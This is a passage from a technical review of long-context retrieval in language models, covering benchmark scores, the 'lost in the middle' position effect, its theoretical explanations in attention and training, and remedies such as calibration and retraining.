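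Progress has not been steady at every company. CodingFleet reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2%. It attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. If that is right, Opus 4.7 may have scored lower partly because it was more ready to decline to answer, as with Claude 2.1, but the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

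### Why Google's and OpenAI's scores don't compare

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 26.3% are not directly comparable, because the companies use different versions of the test and report scores for different input lengths. Google's figure is what it calls a "pointwise value", measured at the full million tokens. OpenAI's covers inputs from about half that length upwards, and the shorter ones are probably easier. Neither company's published table gives a score for the other's models at these lengths.

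Scores reported under the same test name can also differ for the same model. Google's July card gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 71.6% on the eight-needle test, averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives the same model 81.5% on what appears to be the same test. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same team tested both under the same settings.

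Comparing the newest models is even harder because some developers publish no score at full length. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports 97.0% at up to 128,000 tokens but has no figure for a million. Anthropic's overview page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model from November 2026, lists 14 benchmarks, none of them a needle search.

### What a near-perfect MRCR score leaves open

After GPT-6 Astra's release, Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" in this area. That seems right for the kind of search MRCR tests. The scores show that a model can pick one passage out of a million tokens even when seven others match the description in everything but their order. Dilution of attention over a long text, which looked like a serious obstacle in 2023, does not prevent this.

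MRCR doesn't test reworded needles. A request for the second poem about tapirs names both the kind of text and its subject, so the model has words to match. It doesn't have to make an inference like the one from the Kiasma museum to Helsinki. OpenAI and Meta report only MRCR scores in the long-context rows of their tables, and the NoLiMa results above come from models with four and seven billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra would very likely do much better than those models because it has far more knowledge and reasons far better. But MRCR scores can't show whether it would find reworded needles equally well at 4,000 tokens and at a million. Running NoLiMa or Chroma's published needles on the OpenAI and Meta models would answer this directly.

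MRCR's questions also always have an answer, so the test can't show whether models wrongly report that an answer is missing, as ONERULER found. Its conversations are artificial and follow a fixed pattern, so it is easy to generate similar ones for training. Skills learned this way can be narrow. For example, InternLM2-7B-200K's training on single-needle tasks did not carry over to tasks with several needles.

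Finally, an average does not show where the errors are. The 3.7 points GPT-6 Astra lost could come from needles throughout the conversation or mostly from one stretch of it. If they come mostly from one stretch, a user whose key passage falls there would face a much higher risk of error than the average suggests.

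## Experiments that move the answer to the middle of the input

In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the position of the document that contains the answer. Most models did best when that document came first or last in the input. Later experiments extended the test to longer inputs, newer models and questions that require several facts, and their results vary much more.

### One answer among twenty documents

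The questions were 2,655 real Google search queries, such as "who got the first nobel prize in physics". They came from NaturalQuestions-Open, a dataset in which annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia. For each question, Liu and colleagues took the paragraph with the answer and added 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages without an annotated answer that a retriever scored as most relevant to the question. They arranged the distractors in order of decreasing relevance and put the answer paragraph first, last or somewhere in between. A reply counted as correct if it contained any of the annotated answers.

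The inputs were short by current standards. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 20 documents came to about 2,900 tokens and 30 documents to about 4,400.

Two baselines help to interpret the scores. In the closed-book setting the model received no documents and had to answer from what it had learned in training. In the oracle setting it received only the document with the answer. The table gives both, along with the accuracy at five positions among 20 documents:

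| Model | Closed-book | Oracle | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

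GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the answer moved from the first position to the tenth. Its lowest score was below the 56.1% it reached with no documents. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to use only the search results, which would discourage it from answering from memory.

The paper is known for the U-shaped curve these scores form when plotted against position, but the shape varies a good deal between models. The curves for Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct are shallow, with gaps of four to five points. LongChat-13B scored much higher with the answer at the start than in the middle or at the end, where its scores were about the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score had already fallen by 18.6 points of its 22-point drop by the fifth document, so it was weak across most of the input, not just the centre.

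Position also accounts for only part of the loss. Even at its best position, MPT-30B-Instruct scored about 26 points below its oracle result, nearly six times the gap between its best and worst positions. Claude 1.3 scored about 16 points below its oracle result, about four times the gap between its positions. Adding distractors hurt both models far more than moving the answer among the distractors did.

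For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the position of the answer mattered more than the length of the input. With the answer document first, going from 10 documents to 30 lowered the score of the version with a 16,000-token window by only 3.5 points. Moving the answer from first to fifth among 10 documents lowered it by 15.9 points. The longer window made almost no difference on inputs that also fit the shorter one, where the two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other.

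Liu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the U-shaped curve. Some distractors might contain a correct answer that the annotators had missed, but the results were similar on a subset of unambiguous questions. Models might also favour the first search results because such results usually come in order of relevance. When the distractors were shuffled and the prompt said so, accuracy fell slightly at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the curve stayed U-shaped. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors made the task easier and raised every model's accuracy, but accuracy still depended on the answer's position. GPT-4, tested on 500 questions, scored higher than the other models but also had a U-shaped curve.

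### Random keys and values

Answering a question from Wikipedia requires some understanding of language. To test search alone, Liu and colleagues gave the models lists of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, which were long strings of letters and digits. The model received the first identifier of one pair, the key, and had to return the second, the value. The longest lists were about 15,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used 500 examples for each list length.

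Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the right pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at its worst position. When there were 140 pairs and the right one was near the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the key instead of returning its value, which partly explains its low score there.

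Claude 1.3 could find an exact match in a 15,000-token list of random identifiers, but when it answered questions using 20 documents totaling fewer than 3,000 tokens, the distractors lowered its accuracy by at least 16 points. Its errors on the questions therefore came at least partly from having to choose between plausible passages, which the list of identifiers does not require.

### Changing the prompt, the architecture and the training

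In both experiments the question came after the data, so causal masking kept the models from using it while they processed the data. Liu and colleagues therefore tried putting the question both before and after the data. This nearly solved the key-value task for every model, and the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo retrieved the right value every time from 300 pairs. It changed little on the Wikipedia questions, where accuracy rose slightly when the document containing the answer came first and fell slightly when it came later. A model given the key in advance can look for an exact match, but having the question in advance apparently did not help much in judging similar passages.

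Encoder-decoder models process the input with an encoder, in which each token can draw on tokens both before and after it, and then generate the reply with a decoder. One such model, Flan-UL2, had a gap of only 1.9 points between its scores at the best and worst positions of the relevant information, on inputs within its 2,048-token training length. On longer inputs, it too did worse when the information was in the middle. These models were also trained differently from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture, but it does show that the effect of position can depend on input length.

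MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning was a possible cause because its examples often put the instruction at the start, but it reduced the model's gap from nearly 10 points to about four. The Llama 2 results were similar. Tuning roughly halved the 20-point gap of the 13-billion-parameter model and had little effect on the curve of the 70-billion-parameter model.

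The smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, did best when the answer was at the end of the input and gained almost nothing from having it at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found only a recency bias because their models were too small to show a primacy bias as well. If so, models might acquire a primacy bias as they get larger, before they learn to use every position well.

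### Longer inputs often favour the end

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering seven kinds of long-text task, repeated the position test on much longer inputs. It placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, using lists of random keys and three sets of factual questions. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end. Some, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, still favoured the start to some degree, but in long inputs models often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. Kamradt's grid for GPT-4 fits this pattern, since its weak region lay mostly in the first half of the text.

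Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the different shapes depend on the share of the context window that the input fills. They tested this on six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short text containing the relevant facts at the start, middle or end of irrelevant filler, and filled between 6% and 100% of each window.

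To measure the strength of the U, they combined the accuracies at the first, middle and last positions, $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$, as follows:

$$I=\begin{cases}(a_F-a_M)+(a_L-a_M) & \text{if } a_F>a_M \text{ and } a_L>a_M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the tenth position as the middle of 20 documents, the value is 31.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 6.4 for Claude 1.3. It is zero for LongChat-13B, which scored 0.3 points lower with the answer at the end than in the middle. Yet LongChat-13B's accuracy varied by 16 points across positions, so a model can be very sensitive to position without showing the lost-in-the-middle effect.

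All six models showed a clear U-shaped accuracy curve when the input filled up to half of the context window. With longer inputs, accuracy for answers at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while the advantage for answers at the end stayed about the same. Veseli and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who found the effect had used inputs of at most about 6,000 tokens, and one group that did not find it had used about 100,000.

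The halfway point is probably not a general rule. In the 2023 experiment, 20 documents filled about 72% of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and 18% of the longer version's, but the two curves were almost identical, and the start was the best position in both. The two versions may have been nearly the same model with different limits, in which case input length should not be measured as a share of the advertised window. It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to windows of a million tokens, eight times the largest that Veseli and colleagues tested.

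Their study also compared simple lookup with reasoning. One text stated that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The lookup question was whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When the researchers counted only cases where the model had answered the lookup question correctly, most of the effect of position on reasoning disappeared. This suggests that once the models had found the facts, they reasoned almost equally well wherever the facts appeared in the text.

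Other studies found no U-shaped pattern. Hong and colleagues saw no notable difference between 11 needle positions in their *Context Rot* experiments, even though accuracy fell as inputs got longer. In their word-copying task, however, models were most likely to put the one different word in the right place when it came early, especially in long texts. But a word near the start of the input is also near the start of the copy, where the model has had less chance to miscount, so this result may have little to do with how models read the input.

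*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes from earlier work that some models are biased towards the start of the input and others towards the end. For inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, then, "lost in the middle" is often the wrong description even when position matters.

### Questions that need several facts

Many questions draw on several documents, and the distance between those documents can matter as well as their positions. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine facts from two, three or four documents. They used 11,200 questions from three datasets and gave the models 20 documents with each question.

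There are 190 ways to place two documents among 20 positions and 4,845 ways to place four, so the researchers tested only eight or nine arrangements per question type. In five of them the needed documents were adjacent, and in the rest distractors separated them. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B generally did better when the documents were adjacent. Asking the models to reason step by step usually raised their accuracy but did not remove the differences between arrangements.

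The comparison doesn't fully separate distance from position, because two adjacent documents can both be at the very end, where many models do best, while two distant ones can't. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) separated the two more carefully with a benchmark called LongPiBench. Each task had ten relevant items, such as rows in a table or entries in a programming manual. One experiment kept the items together and moved the group through 16 positions. The other spread the items out in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced, and varied the starting point at random.

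The nine models received inputs of about 32,000 tokens. Moving the group of items had little effect on most of the larger models, except on a programming task. Qwen2.5-7B did much worse when the group was in the middle, but the 14-billion-parameter version showed little of this drop. Spreading the items out affected both small and large models. In the two search tasks, the models found fewer items as soon as there were gaps between the items, and the losses grew more slowly as the gaps widened. Scores on the programming task varied by 20 to 30 percentage points as the spacing changed.

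Larger models had thus become better at using a passage in the middle of the input, but not much better at collecting scattered passages. A test that moved a single needle would have missed this weakness. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. More recent models may collect scattered items better, since they found nearly all the needles in harder search tests.

### Four low-cost models from 2025

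Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested four newer models at up to their full advertised length. They planted invented facts about fictional characters in the novels of Honoré de Balzac, condensed to the required length. In the main experiment, one paragraph held all the facts, and its depth varied from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The questions asked the model either to repeat a fact or to draw an inference from one or more facts. The table gives the results under the standard prompt:

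| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Facts repeated correctly at full length | Correct inferences at full length | Effect of depth, averaged over all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 98% | Almost none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 92% | Almost none for repeating facts |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 88% | Drop to about 80% at 50% depth |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 48% | U-shaped, with inference near 50% in the middle |

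Input length can't explain the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash made hardly any errors on by far the longest texts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the clearest U-shaped curve on texts less than a fifth as long.

When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told the models not to make anything up, GPT-5 mini's score for repeating facts from full-length inputs fell from 89% to 72%. The failures were concentrated in the middle and later parts of texts that filled more than 60% of its context window. As in ONERULER, allowing models to report that an answer was missing led to false reports, but here the risk also depended on the answer's position.

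A second experiment scattered ten facts through a full-length text. GPT-5 mini repeated all ten correctly when most of them were near the two ends, but none when they clustered around the middle. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report a probability of about 1 in 90,000 that chance would produce such a difference. That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but each set of ten came from one reply to one text, so the experiment is closer to one success and one failure. They attribute the failure to the combination of scattering the facts and placing them where attention is weakest. For GPT-5 mini, position alone seems at least as likely an explanation, since the facts near the two ends were scattered too. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are clearer evidence that scattering does harm by itself, because it got at most 20% of the inferences right even when the facts were near the ends.

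### Position tests on models of 2026

The most direct rerun of the 2023 experiment on large recent models is from October 2026. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used 20 documents, the same five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two DeepSeek models and five Qwen3 models without extended reasoning. The figures below are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points:

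| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the curves still had a faint U shape, but GPT-5.2's gap in English was about 2 points (ten questions out of 500), compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. When Li and colleagues let the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, the curves became even flatter.

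This test was easier than the original in one respect, since its distractors were random passages rather than the ones most similar to the question. That probably explains some of the improvement, but not all of it, because the 2023 models also showed position effects with random distractors. Repeating the test with retrieved distractors would show how much of the old weakness remains in the large models.

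Smaller open models still show the U-shaped pattern clearly. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports it in three sizes of Qwen3. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it in Vicuna-7B, an older model, on 452 questions with retrieved distractors. Accuracy was 62.8% with the answer first, 51.3% with it fifteenth and 63.5% with it last. The same paper reports that further training on a few thousand examples removed the dip in the middle.

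Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that the results depend on the task and the wording. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* tested Google's Gemma 4 on texts that contradicted each other and measured how much their order influenced its answer. The influence varied at least fivefold with the headers above the texts and with how closely their wording matched. When the prompt's description of the sources competed directly with their order, the description had about four times the effect. A position curve measured with one prompt may therefore poorly predict the same model's behaviour with another.

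*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) moved an instruction through five positions in the files that tell programming assistants how to behave. It detected no U-shaped effect of position, but the experiment was too small to rule out a weak one. Position may matter less for such instructions because they apply throughout a task, so the assistant doesn't have to find them in response to a question.

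### Which models, tasks and lengths show the effect

The evidence for a U-shaped curve is strongest for small and medium-sized open models that must pick one answer from about 20 similar passages in inputs of a few thousand tokens. The leading commercial models of 2023 had the same weakness. For large models from late 2025 and 2026, the English results suggest that a gap of two or three points, which few users would notice, remains on such inputs. The gap can be larger in other languages, as the Arabic results for DeepSeek-V4 show.

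At 100,000 tokens and beyond, the effect of the answer's position varies by model. Many of the open models tested in 2024 and 2025 did best when the answer was near the end of the text. Some low-cost commercial models from 2025 did clearly worse when it was in the middle, while others did almost as well there as elsewhere. Models are more likely to struggle when a task requires several scattered facts than when it requires only one, but most of the evidence for this comes from older models.

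The effect of position is least certain for a leading model of late 2026 given several hundred thousand tokens of input. GPT-6 Astra averages 96.3% on eight-needle search, so its accuracy could be low at some positions, but not across a wide range of them. If all its errors fell within one tenth of the positions, accuracy there would be about 63%, and if they were spread over half of the positions, about 93%. Reporting the existing results by position would show which is closer to the truth, without a new test.

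## Why the middle of the input gets less weight

One explanation for the U-shaped accuracy curve is that the Transformer's design gives information at the two ends of an input easier routes to the point where the model produces its answer. Another is that models learn to favour the ends because their training tasks reward it. Both can be partly right. Researchers have tested them by changing the attention weights or the training data and checking whether accuracy improves for information in the middle.

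### A toy example with four tokens

This calculation is only an illustration and is far simpler than any real model. Take four tokens and two layers, and let every token average equally over itself and all earlier tokens. The causal mask produces this pattern when no token matches any other better than the rest. In the second layer, token 4 averages the four mixtures that the first layer produced. Token 1 makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is

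$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.52$$

Token 4 appears only in the last mixture, so its share is a quarter of a quarter, or 0.06.

Real Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps part of its own information. Suppose that each layer keeps half of its input and takes the other half from the average:

| Token 4's final weight on | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
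|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Averaging plus residual connection | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The values in the lower row form a U, but that shape depends on the numbers chosen. With ten layers instead of two, token 1 would get 0.87 and token 4 only 0.01.

### Causal masking favours the start

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the upper row. The proof leaves out residual connections and assumes that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, so that every earlier token always gets some attention. Under these assumptions, the share of every token except the first shrinks exponentially as layers are added, whatever the text is about. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it, and each layer adds a little more.

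The same happens, but more slowly, when each token can attend only to nearby tokens, as in some layers of Gemma 4. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label. Even when the right item was equally likely to appear at any position in the training examples, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

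This theory explains only one side of the U. It also predicts that a very deep model would rely almost entirely on the first token, which real models do not do.

### Residual connections restore the end

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended the toy calculation to any number of tokens and layers. It describes a model before training, when random weights make all the attention scores nearly equal. For a long input, let $x$ be the position of a token, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, its influence on the last token after $H$ layers is

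$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the weight is the same at every position, but with more layers it rises without limit towards the start of the input. Residual connections add a spike of size $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token, where $H$ is the number of layers and $\alpha$ is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention.

To check this, Chowdhury ran Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights on a 2,048-token input and measured how much a small change to each token affected the model's final state. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, so the U-shape exists before training. Removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference.

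However, the spike is only one token wide. In a question-answering prompt, the last token belongs to the question or the formatting, so the spike can't explain why models do well when the answer is in the last document. In the pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, the last 10% to 15% of the input had a strong influence, so training must have produced this wider effect.

Chowdhury also describes the middle as a "dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$, or about $4\times10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. That figure comes from the formula without residual connections. In the actual untrained network, the peak was only about 100 times as high as the lowest point.

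Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the assumption of equal attention with the assumption that later tokens attend, on average, to later positions than earlier tokens do. This held almost without exception in the models they measured. They then proved that extra layers shift influence towards the start of the input, while stronger residual connections shift it towards the end. A position encoding that favours recent tokens also shifts it towards the end. Whether influence is U-shaped depends on the balance between these effects.

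They also worked out that, in an infinitely deep model, influence collapses onto the first token if and only if the layers' attention shares add up to infinity. Residual connections alone therefore don't prevent collapse, since a constant share of one half, as in the toy example, still leads to it.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then measured the attention share of each layer in ten pretrained models and used it to predict the influence of each position. They defined the error as the average distance influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the input's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 0.62 when the predictions ignored residual connections, 0.60 when they used a fixed share of one half, and 0.09 when they used the measured shares. They also strengthened or weakened the attention part in six models, and the theory correctly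 predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

This is good evidence that the theory describes how influence spreads through real models. But the main experiment used inputs of only 256 tokens, and it measured influence rather than accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval for future work.

### Position encoding and longer inputs

Some models use a position encoding that subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that, without residual connections, the total weight on a token $x$ places back after $t$ layers is then roughly proportional to

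$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes through which information can travel, and distant tokens have more of them. The second factor penalizes distance. The product peaks at $x=t/(e^m-1)$, so with ten layers and $m=0.8$, the value used in the experiments, the peak is about eight tokens back. More layers move it towards the start of the text, and a larger penalty moves it towards the end. There is only one peak, so the mask and the distance penalty together produce a hump rather than a U.

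Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect in their analysis, which considers only its slowly rotating components. The exponent of the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it is 100 times as large at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000. This might help explain why Yen and colleagues, and Veseli and colleagues, found that many models favour the end of long inputs. Chowdhury's formula can't explain a shift towards the end as inputs get longer, because it depends only on position as a fraction of the input's length and gives the same curve at 2,000 tokens as at 200,000.

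### Attention sinks

In trained models, many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, the head learns to put them where they have little effect on the output.

Wu and colleagues argue that sinks form on tokens that can pass information to every other token. This matches two observations from real models. When attention covers only nearby tokens, the sink forms on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token within that range. When all tokens can attend to a shared group at the start, every token in that group becomes a sink. Sinks also appeared in small networks they trained on data with no preferred position.

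An attention sink is often a single token, such as a marker at the start of the text, so it does not necessarily help a model use the first document. Researchers have to disrupt sinks to find out whether they affect recall.

### The training explanation

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, made that test as part of a different explanation. They propose that the U-shape is an adaptation to training that sometimes requires the whole input and sometimes only its most recent part. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 words, using tasks from research on human memory:

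| Training task | What the model had to recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | The whole list, in any order | Nearly perfect recall, usually starting with the first word |
| Running span | The last one to seven words | Better recall of words nearer the end |
| Both together | The last few words, then the whole list | U-shaped recall in both GPT-2 models; nearly perfect recall in Llama, starting from either end |

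The advantage of the end follows from the training, because every running-span question requires the last word, but only about one in seven requires the seventh from last. The advantage of the start is harder to explain, since free recall requires every word equally. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang attribute it to processing text in order. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, also showed this advantage in free recall, but T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, did not.

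The models might do well on the start of the list only because they write it out first, as in Chroma's word-copying task. But the U-shape also appeared in a second task, in which the models saw a short excerpt from a list of symbols and had to supply the next few, though it was again weaker in Llama.

The researchers then disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received more than 80% of the attention on average. In free recall, accuracy fell most for the first word but also fell for the rest of the list. Running-span accuracy did not change significantly. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shape entirely. Sinks therefore seem to help models recall the whole input, as well as giving the start its advantage. The intervention was crude, however, because it disrupted whole layers, not just their attention to the first token.

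It is unclear how closely these tasks resemble the training of commercial models. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggest that language model training might make similar demands, because the next word in ordinary text depends mostly on the words just before it, and in later training the instructions for a reply usually come at the start of the input. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often information at each position helps the model during training.

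### Where the explanations conflict

Chowdhury calls the U-shape a "structural inevitability", whereas Salvatore, Wang and Zhang regard it as a response to the tasks in training. They disagree most clearly about the effect of training that rewards every position equally. The middle should stay weak if the model's design matters more, but accuracy should become nearly even across positions if training does.

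Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data that differed in where the answers appeared. When the answers were evenly spread, the networks favoured the start but showed no U-shaped pattern. The U appeared only when the answers were always first or last, and only in networks with a position encoding. When the answers were always in the middle, networks with a position encoding learned to favour the middle. Without a position encoding, the causal mask produced a preference for the start whatever the data. The data could therefore override the mask in small networks with a position encoding, but the bias may be harder to correct in a model with dozens of layers.

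The explanations are compatible if the model's design creates an initial bias and training then strengthens or weakens it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang themselves treat processing the input in order as necessary for its start to have an advantage.

Some of the evidence fits either view. Chowdhury found that the gap between the most and least influential positions grew from about 100-fold in untrained Qwen2 to about 1,000-fold after pretraining, and concluded that ordinary training does not overcome the design. But if nearby words are the most useful for predicting the next one, a model that simply adapted to its data would also give the middle less influence.

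A better test would train several copies of a full-sized model on data that differed only in the position of the useful information, and measure accuracy at each position throughout training. If the copies trained on evenly spread answers kept a large U, that would favour the design explanation. The reverse experiment would train an encoder-decoder model such as T5 on tasks that depend mainly on the start and end of the input. A strong U would show that the data can produce the effect without the mask.

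### Subtracting the positional part of attention

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether uneven attention causes the errors. When they gave Vicuna-7B 20 documents, average attention was highest near the start and end and lowest in the middle, even after they shuffled the documents. They treated the attention a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bias that depends only on its position. To estimate the bias, they moved a meaningless document through every position and recorded how much attention it received at each one. They then subtracted that amount from the attention the real document in the same position received.

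The corrected attention values were a much better guide to relevance. With the answer in the middle of 20 documents, they ranked the right document among the top three in 68% of cases, while raw attention did so in 21%, barely above the 15% expected by chance. The model's attention therefore reflected relevance in many cases, but its bias toward certain positions hid this.

Hsieh and colleagues next used the corrected values to redistribute attention in the upper half of the layers while the model answered. SynthWiki, one of their two question sets, is about invented people, so the model can't answer from memory. The table gives results for 20 documents, and the gap is between the best and worst of three positions (first, tenth and last):

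| Model and questions | Accuracy with answer in the middle | Gap between positions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, NaturalQuestions | 47.3% → 56.2% | 24.6 → 14.7 |
| Tulu-2-7B, NaturalQuestions | 35.3% → 43.1% | 21.6 → 18.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, SynthWiki | 43.6% → 51.2% | 16.6 → 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-7B, SynthWiki | 60.3% → 75.2% | 35.5 → 21.0 |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points in every case, so uneven attention causes some of the errors. But the gap between positions never closed, and it grew slightly in one case, because accuracy at the ends often rose too. On NaturalQuestions, the correction lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 5.5 points when the answer came first. The rest of the gap may have another cause, or the correction may be too simple. The correction is also slow, since it requires an extra run of the model for each document position.

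The uneven attention could have come from the model's design or its training, and this experiment can't show which. Hsieh and colleagues say the root cause is unclear.

### Training on answers that lie anywhere

An and colleagues changed the training data without changing the model's design. They built long texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from segments of about 128 tokens and had GPT-4-Turbo write questions about one or more of the segments. They put the segments in random order, so the answer could be anywhere in the text. They then trained an existing model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on 1.4 million of these examples along with some shorter material, and called the result FILM-7B.

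On three search tasks with inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9. The gap between the best and worst positions, averaged over the tasks, shrank from 56.2 points to 13.9. FILM-7B has the same causal mask and residual connections as the original model, so the severe position effect this design allows can be reduced without changing the design.

The experiment doesn't show that the even spread of answers was responsible, because the model also got a lot of practice at searching long texts. Training a second model on the same questions, with the answers always near the ends, would have separated the two effects. Position encoding also mattered. In a smaller run with a fifth of the data, raising the rotary encoding's base value tenfold, which slows its rotation, cut the gap from 23.6 points to 14.3.

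The average score on nine more realistic long-text tasks also rose, from 30.6 to 39.9, but nearly all of the gain came from question answering. Scores on the three summarisation tasks rose by at most half a point, which suggests that learning to find facts anywhere in a text does little to improve summaries.

### Steering attention towards the middle

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* describes a way to increase attention to chosen passages without retraining the model. The researchers compared the keys of the same text when a question was relevant to it and when it was not, and found directions in which the keys consistently shifted. Strengthening those directions in a passage's keys makes later tokens attend to the passage more.

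They tested this on three sizes of Qwen3 with 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. Strengthening attention to roughly passages 5 to 25 raised accuracy in the middle enough to turn the curve's low point into a peak. Strengthening attention to all 30 sometimes made the dip in the middle slightly deeper. The improvement therefore came from favouring the middle over the ends rather than from stronger attention overall. In the 8-billion-parameter model, changing only 41 or 48 of the 288 sets of keys nearly flattened the curve, with little loss of accuracy at the ends.

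As with calibration, the models could use information in the middle once it received more attention. The method is still less useful as a remedy because someone has to decide in advance which passages to favour. Adding attention also does not always help. An earlier steering method, PASTA, generally made the models less accurate than they were without it.

### Why a built-in bias need not survive training

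The calculations for untrained models assume that all attention scores are nearly equal. Training changes this, and because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, a modest difference in score can offset a large disadvantage. As a rough guide, a token could overcome a hundredfold disadvantage in a single attention step if its score were 4.6 higher, since $\ln 100\approx4.6$. A single head that gives the answer a high weight can also pass it directly to the end of the input, even if the answer's position has little influence on average.

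The middle of the input has a weak influence on the output, and Chowdhury points out that the training signal, which adjusts the model's weights, is weaker there in the same proportion. A model should therefore learn to use those positions more slowly. Enough training examples with answers in the middle could make up for this, and FILM-7B's results suggest that they largely do.

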